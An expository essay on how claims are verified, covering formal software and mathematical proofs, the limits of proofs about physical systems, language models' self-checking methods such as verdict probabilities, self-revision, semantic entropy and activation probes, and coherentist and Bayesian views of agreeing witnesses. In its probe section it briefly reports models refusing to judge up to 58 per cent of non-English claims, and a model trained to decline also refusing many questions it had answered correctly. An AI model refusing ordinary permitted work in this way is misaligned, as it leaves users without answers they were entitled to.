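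Proofs about software have grown in the same way. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. An input of just 100 bytes has more than $10^{240}$ possible values, so testing cannot cover them all. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem that turned such tests into theorems about 123 libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML-parsing library.

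The theorems establish a limited kind of safety, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes. They cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. For any input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of processor, so they run different machine code. The theorems also don't rule out a library returning a wrong answer without crashing, unless an assertion in the test would catch it.

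### Proving the wrong statement

A kernel checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether the statement is what its writer meant. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false. The statement is that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Anyone who tried to prove this would discover the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

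Around 38 of the OpenAI papers with Lean code have this problem in a mild form, because the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. Buzzard points out that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the main theorem was checked.

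Fermat's theorem takes one line to state, so a person can check the statement. For the classification, a reader would also have to check the definitions of all the groups on the list, which Xena puts at about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. At the time of the post, Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. In his view, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof does give some evidence against one kind of error. If the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and unprovable. But a proof wouldn't rule out a definition so loose that it let extra groups onto the list, because that would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

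Statements about programs are often wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited a benchmark in which models write programs and prove them correct in Lean. They found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

Careful projects keep the part that people must read as small as possible. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of the messaging app Signal's reference code. Its 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. That is one trusted line for every 250 that the kernel checks, but the trusted lines are still dense and would fill a book.

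### A pump that meets its specification

Even a statement that says exactly what its author meant can leave out something about the world. Suppose a program controls the pump that fills the tank on the hill. It reads the gauge once a minute, switches the pump on if the reading is below 40 per cent and otherwise switches it off. Let $L_t$ be the level at minute $t$ and $r_t$ the gauge reading, both in per cent. The engineer's model makes three assumptions:

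- The gauge is right: $r_t = L_t$.
- The town draws at most 2 points a minute.
- The pump, when on, adds 3 points a minute.

The specification is that a tank starting at 38 per cent or more never falls below 38. The proof is by induction. If $L_t \geq 40$, the pump is off and the level falls by at most 2 points, so $L_{t+1} \geq 38$. If $38 \leq L_t < 40$, the pump is on and the level rises by at least $3 - 2 = 1$ point, so $L_{t+1} \geq 39$. Either way the level stays at 38 or above, so the same reasoning applies to the next minute. A kernel would accept a formal version of this proof.

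Suppose the gauge jams at 70 when the tank is at 70. The program reads 70 every minute and never starts the pump. If the town draws 2 points a minute, the tank is empty after 35 minutes. The program has followed its instructions and the proof contains no mistake, but the first assumption is no longer true. A burst pipe would make the second assumption false.

The engineer could add another gauge and prove that an alarm sounds whenever the two differ by more than 5 points. That would help if one gauge jammed, but not if frost jammed both at the same reading. Each improvement replaces an assumption with a weaker one, and someone still has to check whether the weaker one holds.

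### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer turned this gap into a general objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 1988. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had argued that proofs about programs would never earn the trust that mathematical proofs do. They said that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, discussing and reusing its proof, and that nobody would do this with thousands of dull lines about a program. Fetzer thought the real difficulty was a different one, which better readers or checkers would not remove.

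Fetzer distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program that makes a physical machine do things. Proof can be applied to an algorithm, or to a program on an abstract machine, whose rules are true by stipulation. But a real machine executes instructions through cause and effect, which people can learn about only from experience, and experience never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that a proof could not guarantee how a program will perform, even in theory. He accepted that one can prove what will happen if the machine behaves as the axioms describe, but held that showing it does behave that way requires a different kind of evidence.

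Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal in 1989 to say that the article was ill-informed and misrepresented their field. They said people in the field already knew that their proofs were about models. John Dobson and Brian Randell agreed that specialists knew this, but thought the public had heard a stronger claim. Jon Barwise, a logician, replied that the gap between a model and the world exists wherever people apply mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about a model of the bridge, and few people would call the calculation pointless.

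Fetzer's central claim seems right, and his critics mostly granted it, but proofs about programs can still be useful in practice. If the pump program has a valid proof and the tank still runs dry, the engineer can rule out the program's logic and check the gauge, the pump, the pipes or the machine running the program. Proofs also cover more of the machine than most did in 1988. The Signal and OSS-Fuzz proofs are about compiled machine code, so they don't require assuming that the compiler translated the source correctly. In August, Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof about seL4, the core of an operating system. It shows that, on a common type of processor, seL4 stops applications from learning one another's data without authorisation. The company publishes a list of the assumptions behind the result.

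Anthropic's project used both proof and testing for an interpreter that Claude wrote for part of the Python language. The proof shows that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. It can't show that CPython actually behaves that way, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95 per cent of cases and that the mismatches, roughly 850 by that figure, all came from known edge cases.

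Fetzer's point also applies to the checker, which runs on a physical machine. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Most people who accept that proof are relying on a report that a computer accepted it, so their reason for believing the theorem depends on observation, even though the theorem itself doesn't.

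### Which of the five claims a proof settles

Of the five example claims, only 17 × 23 = 391 follows from definitions and rules alone. Calculation can still help check the others. The scores that Karpowicz gives for "fox" and "dog", 1.305 and 0.525, imply that "fox" should be $e^{0.78} \approx 2.18$ times as probable as "dog", and the reported 31.6 and 14.5 per cent are in that ratio. The figures are therefore consistent, but we can confirm that the paper reports 31.6 only by reading it. Similarly, a simple rule converts Elizabeth's official year of death, 1602, to the modern 1603, but the date to convert must come from a record.

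A proof about the mayor would need premises such as "Keller won the last election" and "Keller has not resigned", which are also claims about what people did. The pump theorem guarantees that the tank is at least 38 per cent full as long as the theorem's assumptions hold, but that doesn't establish whether the tank is more than half full.

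## A model checking its own answers

Definitions and axioms can't establish who the mayor of a town is, but developers can still use the model to test its answer without looking anything up. They have four main ways to do this. They can ask the model whether the answer is true, have it criticise and rewrite the answer, sample many answers to the same question and measure how much they vary, or train a classifier on the model's internal activations. All four are knowledge-only checks, so they are limited by the model's stored knowledge, but some get much closer to that limit than others.

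Researchers usually compare such checks by AUROC. If a check gives every answer a score, its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. A check that gave every right answer 0.52 and every wrong answer 0.51 would have an AUROC of 1, even though its scores would be poor estimates of the probability that an answer is right.

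### Asking whether the answer is true

The prompt for this check contains the question, the proposed answer and a request for a verdict. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, use the words "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." A program can then read the word that the model produces, but the probabilities behind that word contain more information. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asks for "True" or "False", adds up the probability of every spelling of "True" as the next token ($p_T$), does the same for "False" ($p_F$), and computes

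$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{p_T}{p_T + p_F}.$$

If the spellings of "True" have a total probability of 0.54 and those of "False" 0.06, the score is 0.9.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, using models with up to 52 billion parameters. This probability separated right answers from wrong ones in trivia, arithmetic and programming, and did so better when the prompt also showed the model a batch of its own alternative answers. The probabilities were well calibrated if the prompt included worked examples, and less so without them. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. These predictions were good for the kinds of question used in training but poorly calibrated on others.

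A model's probabilities can contain information that its answers do not. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, and half the conclusions were valid, so its accuracy was 50 per cent. But its score for "YES" usually exceeded its score for "NO" by more when the conclusion was valid, and ranking the problems by this margin gave an AUROC of 0.887. Counting the answer as "YES" only when the margin exceeded a cut-off chosen on other problems raised accuracy to 81.0 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead raised it to 81.9 per cent, mostly by shifting all the margins together, which left their order much the same. This may be why examples helped calibration more than ranking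 in the 2022 experiments.

Asking for a verdict costs an extra run of the model, while the probability of the answer itself is already available. Phalod compared the two on multiple-choice questions. For an answer with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$ to a question $q$, the plain score is

$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(t_j \mid q, t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}),$$

or the same sum divided by $L$, so that long answers do not lose merely by being long. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The AUROC values for some of the models were:

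| Model and questions | Average per token | Sum over tokens | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, science | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Phi-2, science | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| Qwen-7B, misconceptions | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, misconceptions | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, misconceptions | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

The sum is not an exact comparison, because it sometimes picks a different answer and then ranks that one. On science questions, asking the stronger models whether their answers were right clearly helped. On misconceptions, the sum did better for Qwen-7B, and TinyLlama's score of 0.363 means that it tended to rate its wrong answers above its right ones. One plausible reason is that text repeating a misconception teaches a model both to give the wrong answer and to rate it as correct. Phalod says that the experiment doesn't establish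 this, since the two sets of questions differ in several ways, and all five models are small by current standards.

The wording of the request also affects how well a model judges answers. Changing the opening sentence raised a smaller Qwen model's AUROC on misconceptions from 0.548 to 0.620. Jang and colleagues changed the question to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" or reversed the meaning of the permitted replies, for example by making "No" mean correct. The AUROC of the models' verdicts fell by 0.127 on average, even though the models were judging the same answers.

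### Drafting, questioning and revising

A developer can have the model revise an answer as well as score it. In a common procedure, the developer prompts the model first for an answer, then for a critique of that answer, and finally for a revision based on the critique. Another procedure turns the draft's claims into questions. If the draft says that Elizabeth I died at Richmond in 1603, the model answers separate questions about where and when she died, then corrects anything in the draft that its new answers contradict.

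Early reports described large gains from having models check their own answers. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve on reasoning problems when nobody told them whether their first answer was right. Some of the earlier gains had depended on that information. Later work has therefore counted separately how often revision corrects a wrong answer and how often it makes a right answer wrong.

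Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, did this for 29 open models. If $A$ is the share of first answers that are right, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1 - A)R - AH.$$

Revision therefore pays only when $A$ is below $R/(R+H)$. Four of Zhang's cases show how the terms combine:

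| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic problems | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic problems | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading questions | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

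The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one was far less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. It still lost accuracy because it had few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose. Its first score was above 86.6 per cent, the point at which corrections and new errors would have balanced. The smaller model's large gain should be treated with some caution, because its first score of 17.4 per cent is very low for that model on arithmetic problems. The second pass may partly have made up for first answers that were too short or badly formatted.

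Across all of Zhang's settings, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on problems about cause and correlation. All five revision prompts that Zhang compared lowered average accuracy on the reading questions, and the most neutral one lowered it least. Zhang also trained a classifier to decide from the first answer whether to revise it. For one Qwen model on reading questions, revising every answer reduced accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while revising only those the classifier selected raised it to 86.0. In another case the classifier blocked every useful revision and prevented a gain of almost 28 points. Zhang calls these results exploratory because some of the decision rules may have been tuned on the questions used to score them.

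How well a model corrects its own answers seems to depend a lot on what the question provides to check them against. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several kinds of task, including satisfiability problems, which might ask for values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that make "($a$ or not $b$) and ($b$ or $c$)" true. Finding values for a long formula is hard, but anyone can substitute proposed values and see whether every bracket comes out true. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on these problems from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent without making any right answer wrong, and raised Mistral Large's from 34.6 to 65.0. The formula in the prompt determines which answers are right, so reasoning can settle these claims.

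Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, gave a different result. On its multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku's score rose from 11.0 to 13.5 per cent after revision, a gain that was not statistically significant. Only 2.5 per cent of its answers were right both times. It changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected a larger number of wrong answers, which looks more like guessing again than like finding mistakes. But when results from the five models were pooled, revision raised scores on every benchmark. On one varied set of reasoning tasks, the gains were larger where other models had judged the answers easy to verify.

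Models may also overlook a mistake because of where it appears. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as 5 × 16 = 96 in a model's own reasoning and asked it to check its work. They then repeated the same claim in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored notes. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the planted arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but flagged 86.7 per cent when they also appeared in the notes. Repeating the claim under another label significantly increased flagging in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, though each had only 30 trials. Part of the effect came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. Even without this, the models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so the repetition increased flagging more than it improved answers.

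### Sampling many answers

A model can choose each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. In an example from *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), four attempts to name the capital of Canada produce "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto".

One use of the samples is to take the most common answer. This removes random slips, as rereading the note about the valve did, but here it selects Toronto, and the capital is Ottawa. The spread of the answers is more informative. Semantic entropy measures that spread over meanings, so that "Toronto" and "The answer is Toronto" count as one answer. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps:

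1. Sample $K$ answers to the question.
2. Use a language model trained to recognise entailment to put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other.
3. Let $p_k$ be the share of answers in cluster $k$, and compute $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$.

The four Canadian answers form clusters with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their entropy is 1.5 bits, out of a maximum of 2 bits if all four differed, which is a strong warning not to rely on "Toronto". If all four answers had been "Toronto", the entropy would have been zero and given no warning. Low entropy shows only that the model answers consistently, so *HalluScan* goes too far in taking it to suggest "factual grounding".

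*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the approach to SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that looks for contradictions between samples, and to 2024 work by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues. Farquhar's team showed that semantic entropy detects confabulations, their term for hallucinations that are arbitrary and change from one sample to the next. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word for almost the opposite, an error that recurs however the question is phrased, so a claim that a method "detects confabulations" needs a definition of the term.

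To check one claim from a long answer, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) draws 25 samples, classifies each as entailing the claim, contradicting it or neither, and computes the entropy of those three shares. The entropy is zero when all 25 samples entail the claim, but also when all 25 contradict it, so a program that uses the score also needs to check which class the samples fall into.

### Reading the activations

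Before it produces a word, a model updates each token's vector in one layer after another. A probe is a small classifier that takes the vector from one of these layers, the activation vector $h$, and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train a probe, researchers feed the model statements that they have already labelled true or false, record $h$ for each, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the true ones and low for the false ones. The model's own weights stay fixed.

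Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, compared 18 methods of checking isolated claims on nine datasets. They used three models with at most about eight billion parameters. Their own probe, INTRA, computes a score at each of the model's middle layers and combines them. The average AUROC values were:

| Method | AUROC |
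|---|---|
| Probability of the claim's wording | 0.688 |
| Asking the model, with ten examples and step-by-step reasoning | 0.720 |
| INTRA, the best probe | 0.733 |
| Asking the model, with five web search results | 0.775 |
| Asking GPT-4.1, a much larger model, without search | 0.840 |

The best probe did only slightly better than asking the model directly, but it needed far less computing. Direct questions also sometimes failed outright, because the models refused to answer for up to 58 per cent of claims in languages other than English. In the last row, a larger model with no documents ranked the claims better than the small models did with search results, so the amount of knowledge a model had stored mattered more here than the method used to extract it.

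Probes did much better on Villuri and colleagues' logic problems. On the small model that always answered "YES", a probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 and classified 89.8 per cent of the problems correctly. The researchers trained it on 29 forms of argument at a time and tested it on the remaining one, so it had not simply memorised the patterns. Most of the information was already in the model's output, where the margin between "YES" and "NO" gave an AUROC of 0.887. In a model with eight billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008. The problems tested only whether a conclusion follows from premises in the prompt, so these results don't show how well a probe can identify facts about the world, such as who is mayor.

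### Whether probes read truth or recall

Early work on probes encouraged the view that models contain an internal signal for truth. Collin Burns and colleagues even proposed a way to find it without any labels. Their method takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$ and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second pushes one of them towards zero, so that the probe doesn't assign 0.5 to every statement.

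Truth satisfies these conditions, but so do many other features. For any way of marking one statement in each pair, a probe that outputs 1 for the marked statement and 0 for the other has a loss of zero. The marked statements might be the ones most people believe, or the ones a character in the prompt has endorsed. Jang and colleagues cite the resulting criticism that such methods need not identify the variable researchers were looking for.

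Labels reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a probe can learn any feature that correlates with the labels in its training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained common probes on statements about cities, medicines or word meanings, and found that the probes transferred poorly to the other subjects. They also tested statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which standard true-or-false probes often confidently classified as true or false. A probe with a third category did better on both tests. Adding its "true" direction to the model's activations made correct continuations more likely, which suggests that the model uses whatever the direction represents.

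*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. The paper's example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". That association helps a model correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of", but it can also lead the model to say falsely that he was born in Chicago. But when asked about an obscure person, the model may name a city without drawing on any stored association.

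To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues asked models for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata. They then blocked the internal connections from the person's name to the answer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, they counted it as an associated error, and otherwise as an unassociated one. For LLaMA-3-8B, probes distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but managed only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated errors. Repeated sampling scored 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. Associated errors were also more common for the people users are likely to ask about, making up 14 per cent of all answers about the most popular people and 1 per cent of those about the least popular.

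Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers follows from how the researchers defined associated errors. They partly address this problem by disturbing other components, which the definition didn't use, and finding the same similarity there. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a high probe score means a statement is true.

A probe can also pick up plausible wording. Villuri and colleagues found that when models write free-form answers, a classifier using ten visible features of the text matched or beat published probes. They also built a task in which plausibility could not help. An ant makes a few moves on a grid, and the model must say whether a proposed final position is right. The false positions are the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone does not indicate whether it is right. On short paths a probe reached 0.70, compared with 0.59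 for the model's own margin, and on long paths the probe fell to 0.58. At least on the short paths, the probe was detecting the result of a calculation.

Jang and colleagues add evidence that models form a judgment separate from the word they produce. A probe trained on the ordinary question had an AUROC of 0.815, which fell to 0.650 on the negated question. After they removed the directions in the activations that changed with the instructions, the AUROC recovered to 0.802.

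Probably no single description fits every probe. When the prompt contains everything needed to settle a question, a probe can read an answer the model has worked out from its activations. For facts about people and places, the activations hold what the model recalls, which is usually true because training text is mostly right about such facts. A better probe might reduce the errors in the Obama case, where the model may also have stored Honolulu, but it would still measure what the model has stored.

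### The mayor who left office

Suppose J. Keller was mayor throughout the period covered by a model's training text, but a successor took office last month. The model answers that Keller is the mayor, and it gives "True" a high probability when asked whether this is true. When it critiques its answer, it finds no conflict with what it learned from the training text, so the revision keeps Keller. Twenty samples all name Keller, so their semantic entropy is zero. A probe detects strong recall and gives the answer a high score.

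Each result would have been the same if Keller had stayed in office. A check's likelihood ratio is the probability of its result if the claim is true divided by the probability of that result if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 1 because the change of mayor left no trace in the weights. If three in ten mayors in Keller's position have been replaced since training, the chance that such a claim is false is three in ten both before and after all four checks. A model that also has today's date and has stored the town's election calendar could reason that its answer may be out of date, which would be useful but would not give the successor's name.

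Other stable errors are easier to correct because the right answer is also in the weights. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they hold the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) sorts errors by whether the model has the knowledge and whether it is certain. When a model doesn't know a birthday, its certainty is usually low, and sampling catches the error. In the Keller case, the model lacks current knowledge but is highly certain. If the knowledge is there, rephrasing the question sometimes brings it out, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* treats such a correction as evidence that the model could access the fact all along. But rephrasing shows only that the two answers conflict, and someone still has to determine which is right.

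*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors that are the same in every sample stay as common or become more common. All four types of detection method it tested performed poorly on the consistent errors. If this trend holds, these checks will miss a growing share of the errors that remain as models improve.

### Deciding which answers need an outside check

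Internal checks are still worth running, because outside checks take time and money and most answers don't need one. At the error rates in Phalod's experiment, about 398 of 1,000 Qwen-7B answers to science questions would be wrong. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of "True" would put only about 60 of those errors in the top half and the other 338 in the bottom half. A perfect outside check of the bottom 500 would therefore find 85 per cent of the errors, compared with about half for 500 answers chosen at random.

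On the questions about misconceptions, the same procedure would find about 63 per cent of the errors, not much better than chance. A developer therefore has to test a checking method on questions like those the system will receive. The developer also needs labelled examples to choose a cut-off, because scores can rank answers well without being accurate as probabilities. For Qwen-7B on science questions, asking the model gave the best ranking of the three methods but the worst calibration.

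A system can also decline to answer when its score is low. With errors limited to 10 per cent, Qwen-7B could answer 46 per cent of the science questions when the score was the probability of "True", and 33 per cent when it was the summed probability of the answer. Training a model to decline is less precise. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82 per cent of new questions of that kind. It also refused 29.5 per cent of questions it had previously answered correctly, but only 28 per cent of those that had produced associated errors.

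The Keller claim would be near the top of any of these rankings, so a system that selected answers for outside checking by score alone would publish it unchecked. A more careful system would also select claims of a kind that can change, such as who holds an office or what something costs, whatever their score. It would add a random sample of the confident answers, since only an outside check of those can show how many stable errors the scores miss.

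## Coherence and agreement as signs of truth

The claim that J. Keller is still mayor passes all of a model's checks on itself because it fits everything else the model has stored. This coherence is some evidence of truth, since many false claims about a familiar subject conflict with something the model has stored. But a set of claims can fit together perfectly and all be false. Philosophers call this the isolation objection and have argued over it for decades, because some of them hold that coherence is what justifies a belief.

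Coherentists start from a puzzle about reasons. The reason for a belief is usually another belief, which needs a reason too, so the series must end somewhere, run on forever or circle back. Foundationalists say it ends in beliefs that need no support from others, such as beliefs about present experience. Coherentists deny that such beliefs exist. In Laurence BonJour's 1985 version of coherentism, coherence justifies a whole system of beliefs, and a single belief is justified by belonging to that system.

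However, coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system can have it without any contact with the world. Olsson (2002) remarks in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality itself. Alternative systems can also be equally coherent and contradict each other. Suppose someone changes Keller's name to Marsh in every letter, news report and council minute that mentions it. The new set contradicts the old one but is exactly as coherent. If coherence were enough for justification, anyone who believed either set would be justified.

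### How coherentists bring experience in

BonJour's reply relied on what he called cognitively spontaneous beliefs, which arise without inference or choice, such as the belief that there is a computer on the desk. Because people don't choose these beliefs, they can't swap Keller for Marsh at will. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, BonJour held that a person can justify such a belief from inside the system by also believing that it arose spontaneously and that spontaneous beliefs of its kind tend to be true. He also imposed an Observation Requirement, under which a system that contains justified beliefs about the world must include the belief that a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs are likely to be true.

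Keith Lehrer pointed out that people also have beliefs about when they form beliefs reliably. If such a belief is true, most of the beliefs formed under the conditions it describes will also be true. If it is false, the person doesn't have knowledge, even if all their beliefs fit together. Other coherentists say that perceiving something already involves believing it, so experience enters the system of beliefs directly.

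To the extent that these replies work, they do so by giving observation a special place. Olsson suspects that any justification BonJour's theory provides comes entirely from the Observation Requirement, but that requirement only asks that the system contain a belief about its own reliability, which may be false. Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence includes a principle of "data priority", which makes observation reports acceptable to some degree on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories of this kind often count as weak foundationalism, the view that coherence can strengthen existing support but can't create it. BonJour had abandoned coherentism by 1999. The replies are little help to someone running a knowledge-only check, which takes in no observations while it runs.

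### Witnesses who tell the same story

In 1946, C. I. Lewis gave an example that made it possible to answer mathematically whether coherence can create support. He imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. A single report would provide little support. But a false witness could have told any of a huge number of stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for several to choose the same one. Lewis compared this coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a large lot several times in a row.

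For Lewis, agreement among witnesses is a sign of truth only if they have not conferred, since liars can agree on a story beforehand, and if each report has some credibility of its own, however slight. BonJour accepted the first condition but rejected the second, writing that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required".

Olsson proved that Lewis was right, given a standard definition of independence. For two witnesses who report the same claim, the proof is short. Let $A$ be the claim, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the two reports. Bayes' theorem gives the odds on $A$ after both:

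$$\frac{P(A\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg A\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid A)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid \neg A)}$$

The witnesses are conditionally independent if, once the truth or falsity of $A$ is fixed, one report does not change the probability of the other. The last fraction then splits into two likelihood ratios:

$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid A)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid \neg A)}=\frac{P(E_1\mid A)}{P(E_1\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid A)}{P(E_2\mid \neg A)}=\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

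A report has no credibility of its own if hearing it alone leaves the probability of $A$ unchanged, which happens exactly when its ratio is 1. Since 1 × 1 = 1, any number of such reports together also leave the probability unchanged. Olsson's theorem extends this to reports that differ but fit together. For example, one witness might say that Robert owns a gun and another that he is a professional criminal. If neither report changes the probability of its own claim, the two together don't change the probability that both claims are true.

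Suppose the claim starts with a probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. Each independent witness with a ratio of 2 doubles the odds.

| Agreeing witnesses | Independent, ratio 2 | Copies of one witness, ratio 2 | Independent, ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 18% | 10% |
| 5 | 78% | 18% | 10% |
| 10 | 99% | 18% | 10% |

A witness who copies another will repeat the report whether the claim is true or false, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. The same is true of documents copied from one origin. Agreement counts against a claim when each witness is more likely to assert it if it is false than if it is true. Ten independent witnesses, each with a ratio of one half, would reduce a claim's probability from 10 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

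A witness can have a ratio of 2 and still be wrong most of the time. If there are ten equally likely suspects, a witness who names the right one only 18 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine, has a ratio of 2. If ten such witnesses all named the same man, he would be 99 per cent likely to be guilty. Lewis's argument depends on that even spread. If every mistaken witness named the same innocent man, perhaps because he looks like a criminal, their agreement would be much weaker evidence of his guilt.

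Even when witnesses' reports are conditionally independent, one report can change the probability of the next. Suppose a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and each witness asserts it 60 per cent of the time if it is true and 30 per cent if it is false. Before anyone speaks, the chance that the second witness will assert it is 33 per cent. After the first has asserted it, the chance rises to 35.5 per cent, because the claim is now more likely to be true. Witnesses who have had no contact may therefore agree more often than chance. This agreement is harmful when it remains above chance even if the claim is false.

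### Definitions of independence and credibility

Michael Huemer published a version of this proof in 1997 and later changed his mind about what it showed. *Weak bayesian coherentism* (Huemer 2007) derives a condition under which two sources without individual credibility can still raise the probability of what they report. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* explains the argument he developed in 2011. Conditional independence rules out much more than copying. A coherentist needs only that, after one witness has asserted $A$, the other is more likely to agree if $A$ is true than if it is false.

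For example, suppose that when a claim is true, two witnesses either both assert it or both keep quiet, each half the time. When it is false, each asserts it half the time, independently of the other. One report alone is no evidence, because its probability is 50 per cent either way. But both witnesses assert the claim 50 per cent of the time when it is true and 25 per cent when it is false. Their agreement is therefore twice as likely if the claim is true, and it raises the claim's probability from 10 per cent, say, to about 18. The example satisfies Lewis's definition of independence, which covered only the case where the claim is false.

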